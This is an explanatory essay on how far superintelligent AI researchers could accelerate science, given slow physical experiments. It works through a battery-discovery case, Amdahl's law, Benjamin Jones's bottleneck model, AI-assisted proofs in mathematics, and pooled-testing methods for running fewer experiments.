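# Whether superintelligent researchers would speed up physical experiments, and how much progress comes from stars or tinkerers

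## What the dispute is about

Scientific research combines mental work, such as reading, forming hypotheses, calculating and planning, with physical work, such as mixing chemicals, building instruments, growing cells and waiting for results. Forecasters disagree about how fast science would move if superintelligent researchers took over the mental work. These are AI systems that do such work much better and faster than the best human scientists. Some forecasters expect a century of progress within a decade. Others expect far less, because cells would still grow at their usual pace and batteries would still take days to test.

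### One battery project, step by step

The positive electrode, or cathode, of a lithium-ion battery largely determines the battery's voltage and how much energy it can hold. One widely used cathode material, NMC811, contains lithium, nickel, manganese, cobalt and oxygen. In *Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out to improve NMC811 with ChatBattery, a system built around language models. They divided the work into eight stages.

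Seven of the eight needed no laboratory. Experts wrote instructions asking for variants with a higher capacity. The language model GPT-3.5 proposed recipes, software checked two databases for earlier reports of them, and a formula gave each recipe's theoretical capacity. This loop ran until it had produced 100 candidates, 89 of them distinct. The team then cut the list to 29 by net electrical charge, to 20 by number of elements (a rough guide to how hard a material is to make), and to three by expected voltage. A further calculation showed that all three had an energy compatible with a stable material, which does not guarantee that anyone can make them.

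The eighth stage was a physical experiment in which chemists made the three powders, built cells from them, and charged and discharged the cells. By the third cycle the new cathodes held 174, 169 and 160 milliampere-hours per gram, compared with about 135 for NMC811 in the same test. The formula had predicted gains of only 4 to 7 percent over NMC811, and it had ranked the second and third materials in the opposite order. A better theory might have come closer to the measured values, and much of the argument among forecasters is about how much closer.

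The project took a few months, and Liu and colleagues estimate that conventional methods usually take several years. No one ran the conventional version alongside it to check. But it is easy to see how the project saved time, because computers can screen far more candidates before lab work begins. *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (2024) describes a search for solid battery electrolytes, the materials that carry ions between the electrodes. The search began with 32.6 million candidates, kept 589,609 that looked stable, and ended with 23.

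Physical work can speed up too, though some steps more than others. *ALBATROSS* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that mixes a liquid electrolyte, builds a coin-sized battery cell and starts its test in about four minutes. The robot can test 48 cells at once and fill every place in roughly 200 minutes, but charging and discharging the cells then takes about six days. At that pace, it can produce data on up to 240 cells a month.

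The robot's throughput, the number of experiments it completes per week however long each one takes, is therefore about 56 cells. A second robot would double that, but it would not shorten serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another no matter how many workers or machines are available. If a chemist needs the results of each batch before designing the next, ten batches take sixty days even with a thousand robots.

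The six-day test is also a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace of the whole process however fast the other steps become. A robot that assembled cells instantly would shorten a batch by only about 2 percent. Lee and colleagues name long-term cell testing, not assembly, as the main bottleneck in judging electrolytes.

### Great minds and many hands

The dispute about AI and science is partly about whether physical experiments would hold superintelligent researchers back, or whether such researchers would find ways to need fewer experiments and run the rest faster. It is also about whether progress has come mainly from a few exceptional minds or from many people tinkering. The evidence on that second question is historical.

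A star researcher is one of the few scientists whose work has far more influence than that of their peers. Studies set different cutoffs for this group, but Albert Einstein meets all of them. Tinkering means improving something by trying variations and keeping what works, with little or no theory to predict the result. For example, a potter might change a glaze slightly at each firing and keep the version that does not crack.

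The battery project included something close to tinkering. After ChatBattery had finished, experts refined the best of its three materials in the laboratory. They produced a lithium-rich version with a capacity 34 percent above that of NMC811, better than anything the AI had proposed. This improvement came from their experiments rather than the model's predictions, though they knew a good deal of theory, so it was not the potter's kind of trial and error.

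If star researchers drive progress, AI that matches them should speed it up greatly, because running a thousand more copies takes only more computers. If tinkerers drive progress, those copies would lack much of what produces it, since they would also need hands, materials and time for failed attempts.

That link between talent and experiments is weaker than it appears. A field may owe its advances to a few people and still stall for lack of data. More such people would then mostly produce more untested ideas. Star researchers may also owe part of their record to well-equipped laboratories. Robots can do some kinds of tinkering, as long as somebody can describe the variations to try. So evidence that a small elite made most discoveries would not settle how fast a datacenter full of AIs as capable as that elite could do the same.

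### How far intelligence could speed up biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a former biologist, gave the reasoning behind one of the fast forecasts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can do anything online that a remote worker can. It has no body, but it can direct people and operate laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, kept that definition and the warning that the response time of the physical world may limit such a system. Fortune (2026) reported his accompanying estimate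 that it could arrive within one to two years.

Amodei rejects both the idea that a country of geniuses would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little. To find a middle position, he borrows from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help. Amodei proposes to study the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, has since turned the phrase into a formula for bottlenecks.

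Five things, on Amodei's list, would run short or stand in the way:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow so fast that a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
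- Constraints from humans, among them the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Only the physical laws are absolute limits. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the others in time, for instance by developing tests in glassware that replace tests on live animals, or by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Much then depends on how long this takes. One objection is that AI would keep improving itself and find ways around them that no human has imagined. Amodei replies in a footnote that AI probably will improve itself, but that this will affect science less than one might think, because more intelligence, like extra pilots in an air force without planes, does not help when something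 else is lacking.

In biology, Amodei thinks powerful AI could raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold, giving the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments and equipment design involve delays, and researchers must go through some irreducible number of rounds to learn what they cannot deduce. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, yet very sceptical of a hundred years in one. These views are consistent if the binding limit is serial time rather than throughput. Although a thousand years in ten is the same average speed as a hundred in one, a single year leaves room for very few rounds of experiment, while ten years leave room for many, with many projects running side by side.

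The tenfold figure rests on a claim about talent. Amodei holds that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, better microscopes, and genome sequencing. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several, which suggests to him that skill matters rather than random search. Many of the discoveries came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects also tended to be scrappy ones that few people thought promising, so money alone does not explain them. And since most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once.

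These are a practitioner's observations, and Amodei calls his forecasts guesses. Each observation can be read another way. The same people may succeed repeatedly because early success brings them funding, equipment and good students. Others have measured how concentrated scientific output is and what explains it. A use for CRISPR that looks obvious now was one of many leads in the 1980s, most of which went nowhere. Microscopes owe much to people who ground lenses and adjusted instruments, so a list consisting mostly of tools is weak evidence for the power of pure thought. The CRISPR delay is still the best of the arguments, because an important fact was in the literature for decades before anyone made the connection.

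### What thinking cannot replace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the opposing case earlier, in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would design still smarter successors and quickly solve every technical problem. In one scenario then in circulation, the AI works out in a few hours how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins to specification, and two days later receives by courier the parts of a device that builds more advanced devices. Kelly thought that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

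Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that one can solve problems merely by thinking about them hard enough, which he calls "a confusion between intelligence and work". He argues that nobody could learn how a cell ages by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it does not yet contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take "calendar time", by which Kelly means days, months or years that no one can compress. Simulation does not remove this limit. A simulated cell can run at any speed, but researchers still have to check it against real cells, which they cannot speed up.

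Part of the scenario that Kelly mocked has happened. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins, and work on it won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Its success counts against Kelly's doubt that old data hold large discoveries, but supports his claim that somebody has to collect the data first.

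Kelly had "no doubt" that AI could accelerate research, and he hoped the acceleration would be significant. Kelly (2017) summarized his position as "Intelligences are only one factor in progress." Amodei could agree, and he uses the same example of physicists who lack accelerator data. Kelly's argument is a strong one against overnight discoveries, but it does little to rule out a tenfold speed-up over a decade.

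*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but says the question is how many it needs and how fast they can be run. An AI might run them faster, more efficiently or in parallel, or choose better ones. Its precedent is the Second World War, which brought radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years, although physical processes ran no faster than before. The precedent is weaker than it looks because engineers were already working on radar and jet engines before the war, and wartime governments paid for factories and test sites as well as scientists. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the progress came from more thinking and how much from more experiments.

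The remaining disagreement between Kelly and Amodei is mostly about how many rounds of experiments are needed. Kelly expects a goal such as immortality to take "many generations of experiments on living organisms", while Amodei expects a new drug to need only "a few tries". If each round of animal experiments lasts six months and depends on the one before, ten rounds take five years, which fits Amodei's forecast, but forty take twenty years, which does not, however clever the researchers are.

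## How much research speeds up when only the thinking gets faster

Another way to approach the disagreement between Kelly and Amodei is to ask how much faster a project would go if the thinking between experiments took no time. That depends mainly on how much of the project's time was spent thinking.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest answer comes from computing. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in the 1960s that a faster component speeds up a program only in the part that uses it. The same holds for a research project whose steps follow one another. Suppose thinking takes a share q of the project's time and AI does it S times faster. The other steps take as long as before, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of

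1 / (1 − q + q/S)

If thinking becomes instant, a project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − q), where q is the share of its original time spent thinking. A project that is half thinking can therefore at most double its pace.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies the formula to whole fields. By a rough estimate, AI could take over about 90 percent of what slows down work in pure mathematics, which would make progress ten times as fast. In commercial aviation the share is perhaps 30 percent, because manufacturers have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and replace expensive fleets. Even perfect AI would make progress in aviation only about 1.4 times as fast. Raising S also soon stops helping much. If AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, the project runs 1.65 times as fast, and infinite speed would raise that only to 1.67.

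Duraisamy offers these shares for the sake of argument and concedes that they could shift once AI crosses some threshold. The formula also leaves out money. A laboratory that no longer pays people to think can spend the savings on more experiments. The economist Benjamin Jones includes that choice in his model of research.

### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks. Developing a cancer drug, for example, might involve finding a mutation that drives the disease, working out the shape of the protein involved, looking for a compound that disrupts it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. People can do every task, and machines can do some. The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines perform. "Machines" here includes microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI.

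Each machine has its own productivity, and Jones combines these into one average, M. The laboratory has a fixed budget and pays the going rate for labor and equipment. It uses a machine wherever the machine produces more per dollar than a person would, and it divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

Most of the results depend on how the tasks combine. For n equally important tasks with outputs r₁ to rₙ, the rate of progress is proportional to

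[(r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

This is a generalized mean, and θ (theta) is the bottleneck parameter. Lower values of θ mean stronger bottlenecks. At θ = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, where excellence at one task makes up for failure at another. At θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, and at θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the value for the worst task alone.

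If two tasks each have an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average of their outputs becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Jones (2026) gave this example in *AI in Research & Development*, a seminar for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and concluded that "bottlenecks kill infinities". Amdahl's law is also a harmonic mean, because the times of successive steps add up.

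### Better machines and wider automation

Suppose machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, and let s be the share of the research budget that goes on machines. In Jones's model, progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With θ at −1, b is one half. Jones sets s at one third because labour makes up about two thirds of research spending in official figures for the United States and other rich countries. With these values, machines ten times as productive would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as productive would make it twice as fast. Infinitely productive machines would make it 2.25 times as fast. Most of the speedup comes from the first improvements, because machines take up less of the budget as they improve, so further gains save little.

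Even 2.25 overstates AI's effect, since that third of the budget also pays for buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, making AI infinitely productive at its half speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

In these calculations people keep doing all their current tasks, but superintelligent researchers would take over many of them. Infinitely productive machines could raise the rate of research to at most 4 times the present rate if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times if they took over 90 percent. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it has to be. At 60 percent automation the machines must be roughly 100 times as productive as today's, and at 80 percent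 only about ten times.

Jones applies this to Amodei's country of geniuses. If θ is −1 and computers can do less than half of what human researchers do, millions of geniuses in a datacenter will not bring a tenfold speed-up.

The ceilings of 4 and 225 assume infinitely productive machines of every kind, including telescopes and centrifuges. Jones notes that ordinary instruments would make such speed-ups harder to reach. If half of the machine tasks stay at their present productivity, his formulas give ceilings of 2.25 instead of 4 and about 18 instead of 225. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over nearly four fifths of the human tasks. Automating all of them would give a 36-fold speed-up rather than an infinite one, which still exceeds Amodei's tenfold forecast for biology.

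Researchers can measure how much of a field's work AI can do. Jones suggests using benchmarks such as PaperBench, which breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system in early 2025 scored 21 percent, and AI has improved greatly since. A similar list for cell biology would include many tasks that someone has to do at a lab bench.

### Where the freed money goes

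A ten-month project might spend seven months on thinking and three on experiments, with thinking also taking 70 percent of the budget. (At θ = −1, a laboratory that divides its money well spends the same share of its money as of its time on each step.) If AI makes the thinking instant and free, only the three months of experiments remain, so the project runs 3.3 times as fast, which is the speedup given by Amdahl's law.

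However, the laboratory still has its whole budget and can now spend all of it on experiments, which is 3.3 times as much as before. If that pays for 3.3 times as many benches and technicians, and the work divides evenly among them, the three months of experiments shrink to about 27 days and the project is 11 times as fast. Jones's formula gives the same figure. When thinking costs nothing and θ = −1, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − s)², where s is now the share of the budget that went on thinking. This is the square of Amdahl's factor, with one factor from the time saved and the other from the money moved to experiments.

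The table gives the speed-up from instant, free thinking for three kinds of project. In the last three columns, the money can be reallocated, and only the value of θ differs between them.

| Share of time and money spent on thinking | Amdahl's law | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 6.1 | 11 | 37 |
| 95% | 20 | 89 | 400 | 8,000 |

The figure of 400 implies that a ten-month project with two weeks of experiments would finish in 18 hours, because the laboratory now has twenty times as much to spend on the experiments. But extra money can't always shorten an experiment. The battery test that Lee and colleagues ran takes six days on any budget, so a ten-month project that includes even one such test could speed up at most 50 times.

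The squared figure fits work limited by throughput, where doubling the money doubles the number of experiments and the speed of results, while Amdahl's figure fits work limited by serial time. Most projects involve some of each and should fall between the two, as long as their list of tasks stays the same. Where thinking is only 30 percent of the work, the choice of formula hardly matters, because both give a factor of two or less. The difference becomes important in fields where most of the work is already thinking.

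### How strong the bottlenecks are

All of Jones's numbers above use θ = −1, and his main evidence for that value is a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019. They used the same type of formula, with the members of a research team as the inputs, and estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. At that value, a team performs more like its weaker members than its stronger ones. If one member works at level 1 and another at level 9, their ordinary average is 5, but their harmonic mean is 1.8.

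The study measured differences between people, and Jones is using it to predict the effect of better machines. He acknowledges this and replies that the same analytic principles apply. But team members can cover for one another in ways that separate tasks often can't. An able scientist can redo a colleague's poor analysis, whereas a better computer cannot take over from a slow centrifuge. Able scientists may also save their best ideas for their best collaborators and give students the safer projects. Teams with a weak member would then do worse even without a bottleneck, and the estimate of θ would be too low. Scientists also differ from one another far less than a superintelligent researcher would differ from any of them, so the estimate may not hold over that wider range.

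Jones has other reasons for expecting strong bottlenecks. Data analysis is a large part of economists' work, and statistical software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, which would take him a lifetime by hand. Yet economists do not seem to understand the economy ten times as fast as they did before computers. Telescopes and microscopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, but astronomers are still puzzled by dark matter. The economist Bronwyn Hall, discussing Jones's paper, observed that computing transformed some of the most important tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the rest. New tools can also create new work for people.

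Jones admits that nobody quite knows how to measure the pace of understanding in economics. Still, these cases make it hard to believe that θ is anywhere near 1, since a huge improvement in one important task would then have sped up the whole field. They cannot show whether θ is −1 or −1/2, so it is much safer to claim only that θ is below zero. In the table, the speed-up for a project that is 70 percent thinking is 11 times for one value and 37 times for the other.

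Errors are another reason θ may be low. An AI that gets 98 percent of the answers right does very well on an exam, because an exam adds up the marks. But a few errors can make a whole research project fail, just as a rocket with 2 percent of its parts missing does not fly. High test scores can therefore overstate what AI would add to a research project, unless a person or a machine catches the mistakes.

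### Fixed tasks and fixed prices

Jones's multiples assume that AI improves and everything else stays the same, but the price of physical work would probably change too. If every laboratory in a field stopped paying for thought and tried to buy 3.3 times as many experiments, equipment makers and skilled technicians could charge more. If the price of experiments doubled, the elevenfold speed-up would fall to between five and six times. Jones argues that fixed prices are a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3 percent of the economy. That is fair for steel or electricity, but less convincing for electron microscopes or laboratory monkeys, which hardly anyone but researchers buys.

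The multiples also apply only at first. Discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out, which economists call fishing out. Jones cites evidence of this for economic growth and for Moore's law, the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. In both cases, he expects a burst of better AI to have a larger effect at first than later.

The more serious objection is that the list of tasks could change too. A good enough theory might make some experiments unnecessary, so the model may underestimate superintelligent researchers. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, use a formula that allows larger gains from better thinking. They split research into generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing, and multiply the productivities of the four stages. Research still stops if any stage has zero productivity, but a tenfold improvement at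 one stage makes the whole process ten times as productive, with no limit on how far such gains can go.

Multiplication makes sense if better thinking raises the yield of each experiment. Suppose one in a hundred materials that chemists make is useful, and an AI's designs raise that to one in ten. The same laboratory then finds ten times as many useful materials without doing any more physical work. But in Jones's model, more thinking can only partly make up for a shortage of experiments. The two formulas reflect different guesses about how many experiments good ideas can replace, and neither paper settles that with data.

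Agrawal and colleagues are still no more optimistic than Jones. They assume that AI will struggle to match human judgment for about ten years, especially where data are scarce, and that weak stages of research will hold back strong ones.

### From the laboratory to the whole economy

A field can speed up tenfold while the economy speeds up much less. Jones calls this the "double bottleneck", because the products of different fields are inputs to something larger, where the slowest fields also limit the total. If half of all industries became ten times as productive and the other half stayed as they were, the harmonic mean of productivity would be only 1.8 times as high. Health is similar, since a person cured of cancer can still die of heart disease.

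Falling prices explain why the successes count for so little. When farmers and chip makers become much more productive, their products get cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. More of it goes to things like restaurant meals, which cooks and waiters produce much as they did fifty years ago, so further progress in farming makes little difference to the economy as a whole. The economist Charles I. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make that user 100 million times as productive.

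Charles Jones has also estimated this effect, as Agrawal and colleagues summarize. Cognitive labour accounts for roughly a third of the economy's output, and automating all of it infinitely well would raise output by only 50 percent. Amdahl's law gives the same answer when q is one third. In Jones's model with Christopher Tonetti, automation proceeds gradually, and output is 4 percent above its previous path after 20 years and 19 percent above after 40. Growth eventually accelerates. In the model, people still do the remaining tasks and improve at them slowly, so it does not describe a world where robots can do those tasks too.

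New ideas may also be slow to reach the firms that could use them. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the American think tank EIG, cites research showing that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to others. If so, even millions of new geniuses might not produce a boom.

All this concerns income and would not slow down a laboratory. Superintelligent researchers could find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease even in a year when output per person hardly grew. Small changes in growth also add up. Benjamin Jones calculates that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

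### Mathematics, where almost nothing is physical

Pure mathematics is the field where q is closest to 1. Mathematicians don't need animals or particle accelerators, and a computer can check their proofs if somebody writes them in a suitable language. Software and AI research also come close, although AI research needs a lot of computing power. If Amdahl and Jones are right, AI should speed up mathematics more than almost any other field, as it did in 2026.

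Checking a proof used to be slow. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. Mathematicians can catch such gaps by formalizing a proof, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can verify every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of copies of its AI model Claude finished in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Their only mathematical guidance was an occasional instruction from one researcher.

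The run began on 7 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. By then Buzzard's project had been going for at least 19 months, so the AI was more than 50 times as fast in calendar time. The speedup also depended on coordination. In early attempts the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which, which let many of them work in parallel.

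Anthropic also describes a smaller experiment, in which agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalized Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Buzzard expects the same techniques to expose errors in published mathematics.

The Fermat and Vinogradov projects both started from proofs that people had already found, and TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls checking "the easier half". The harder half is finding a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the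 proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted it.

Alpöge did some of the thinking. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Months earlier, Claude had tried the problem and obtained a lesser result, which Anthropic published.

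It is hard to say how many years AI saved on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about 2050. But Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had already shown colleagues a draft proof of some 900 pages. Masullo says that the draft has problems and is far from ready. If he can fix them, AI will have saved much less time than the forecasts imply.

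A large number of results is better evidence about a whole field than a single theorem. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, a month after it had solved another of the most prestigious problems in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Duraisamy's tenfold estimate for mathematics therefore looks low, at least for proving and checking statements that somebody has already written down.

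Understanding the results has not sped up in the same way. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) recounts that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians expect to spend months looking for the ideas inside the code. If the next advance depends on them finding those ideas, human reading is now the bottleneck. But it may not, because Buzzard judged the Fermat code "robust enough to be built upon", and other AI systems can build on it whether or not anyone has read it.

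Mathematics also has the advantage that a computer can check answers easily and with near certainty, whereas a biologist usually has to grow cells to find out whether a promising idea is true. Duraisamy expects AI to take over exactly the tasks whose answers a computer can check this way. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

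## Learning more from fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that better thinking can replace many experiments. They accept that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results. But in the book's online supplement (*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*), they argue that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results".

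They describe several ways to make that trade. A researcher might find the answer in existing data, replace a slow test with a faster one, run many quick but unreliable tests side by side, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. A researcher who can't tell which of ten guesses is right might also skip the test and build a device that works whichever is right. Human scientists already do all of this, so the dispute is about how much further a superintelligent researcher could take these methods.

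### Faster tests, weaker tests and no tests

Researchers can sometimes run faster tests by studying something different. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that stick to a chosen protein, so that the agents could learn from several rounds of laboratory results. Each round took about ten days, because a machine can make the strands directly. Rounds with antibodies or other designed proteins take three to six weeks, because living cells have to produce the proteins first. Using aptamers therefore made each round two to four times as fast, but somebody who needs an antibody still has to test antibodies.

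Many weak tests can add up to a strong one. If a quick test gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, a researcher who runs it 11 times and goes with the majority will be right 92 percent of the time, or 97 percent with 21 runs. This works only if the errors are independent. If a drug cures mice but not people, 21 mouse experiments will all give the same wrong answer, and only a clinical trial will reveal the error.

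The supplement's example of skipping a test is GPS. General relativity implies that a clock in GPS orbit gains time compared with one on the ground, because gravity is weaker in orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the satellites carried two clocks, one that used the theory and one that did not. In the usual history, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried one clock, with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. Either way, the engineers could launch without first finding out whether the theory was right. Preparing for both outcomes was easy because there were only two and both were known, whereas a chemist can't design a drug to be safe regardless of how it affects the liver.

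### Ten tests instead of a thousand

In theory, combining tests offers the largest savings. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a week. A chemist who tests the compounds one at a time needs up to 1,000 weeks. If the chemist tests mixtures of them instead, ten tests run in the same week are enough to find the right one.

The chemist numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary. This takes ten digits, which stand for 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first mixture contains every compound with a 1 in the first position, the second mixture every compound with a 1 in the second position, and so on. If compound 613 is the active one, the bacteria die in the mixtures for 512, 64, 32, 4 and 1, which add up to 613, and survive in the other five.

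No scheme can guarantee finding the one active compound among 1,000 with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible patterns of results. In general, finding k active items among n takes at least log₂ C(n, k) tests, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). This limit also applies to a superintelligent researcher.

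The idea of mixing samples dates from 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed it for finding syphilis among US Army recruits. Doctors would test the mixed blood of a group of recruits, and test them individually only if the mixture was positive. The table compares his method with others for the 1,000 compounds.

| Method | Tests | Benches | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compound at a time | up to 1,000 | 1 | up to 1,000 |
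| Every compound separately, all at once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Dorfman's method | about 63 | about 32 | 2 |
| Testing half of the remaining candidates each week | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Mixtures by binary digit | 10 | 10 | 1 |

A laboratory with 1,000 benches gets the answer in a week without mixing anything. The binary scheme needs 99 percent fewer tests, which greatly increases throughput, but it still takes a week.

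The scheme also fails easily when more than one compound is active. If compounds 5 and 8 are both active, the bacteria die in the mixtures for 8, 4 and 1, and the chemist picks compound 13, which is inactive. Other designs can find several active compounds, but they need more tests. By the counting rule, finding ten active compounds among 1,000 takes at least 78 tests and finding a hundred takes at least 465, so mixing is useful mainly when active compounds are rare.

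Noise is another problem. If each test has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, all ten results are right only 60 percent of the time, and a single error points to the wrong compound. Testing every mixture three times and taking the majority result raises that to 93 percent but takes 30 tests. *poolHiTS* (Kainkaryam and Woolf, 2008) describes designs that put each compound into several mixtures, so that researchers can detect and correct errors.

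Testing compounds separately also gives noisy results. Smucker, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Analysis Strategies for Pooling in High Throughput Screening*, describe a search for a drug against *Salmonella*. An earlier search had tested 10,000 compounds once each and found 140 that seemed to stop the bacteria from growing. When the researchers retested those 140, none worked in the intended way. They then tested mixtures, partly so that each compound could appear in more than one test.

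The hardest problem is that compounds affect one another. *Considerations for designing chemical screening strategies in plant biology* warns that mixing may dilute each compound too much, that compounds may react, and that two of them may have opposite effects. Li, Precup and Perkins (2014), in *Pooled Screening for Synergistic Interactions Subject to Blocking and Noise*, warn that one ingredient can mask another's real effect. Dilution alone would probably ruin the binary scheme, which puts about 500 compounds into every mixture. Smucker and colleagues settled on eight compounds per mixture.

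Such small mixtures save fewer tests. *Orthogonal Drug Pooling Enhances Phenotype-Based Discovery of Ocular Antiangiogenic Drugs* describes a search in zebrafish larvae for drugs that stop blood vessels from growing in the eye. The researchers arranged the compounds in grids of 80 and mixed each row and each column, which replaced 80 tests with 18. They tested 1,760 compounds in 396 mixtures and confirmed one hit. Under ideal conditions, 11 mixtures would have been enough, so the number of tests fell about 4.4-fold instead of a possible 160-fold. A superintelligent researcher could do better by predicting which compounds react with each other, but mixing 500 compounds would still dilute each one.

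Similar mathematics applies to finding out what causes what. Working out which of 1,000 genes influence which others can take 999 experiments if researchers change one gene at a time. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, proved that ten are enough if researchers can randomly vary hundreds of genes at once. If they can vary only ten at a time, the paper's formula gives about 265. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and that each experiment supplies enough data to reveal every correlation. Genes in living cells regulate one another in loops, so ten is a best case that does not apply to real cells.

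### How many experiments AI has saved

Researchers can also run fewer experiments by using the results so far to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI that gives every competing hypothesis a probability and picks the experiment most likely to tell them apart. A yes-or-no experiment is most informative when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is 99 percent certain, the experiment provides on average about a twelfth as much information.

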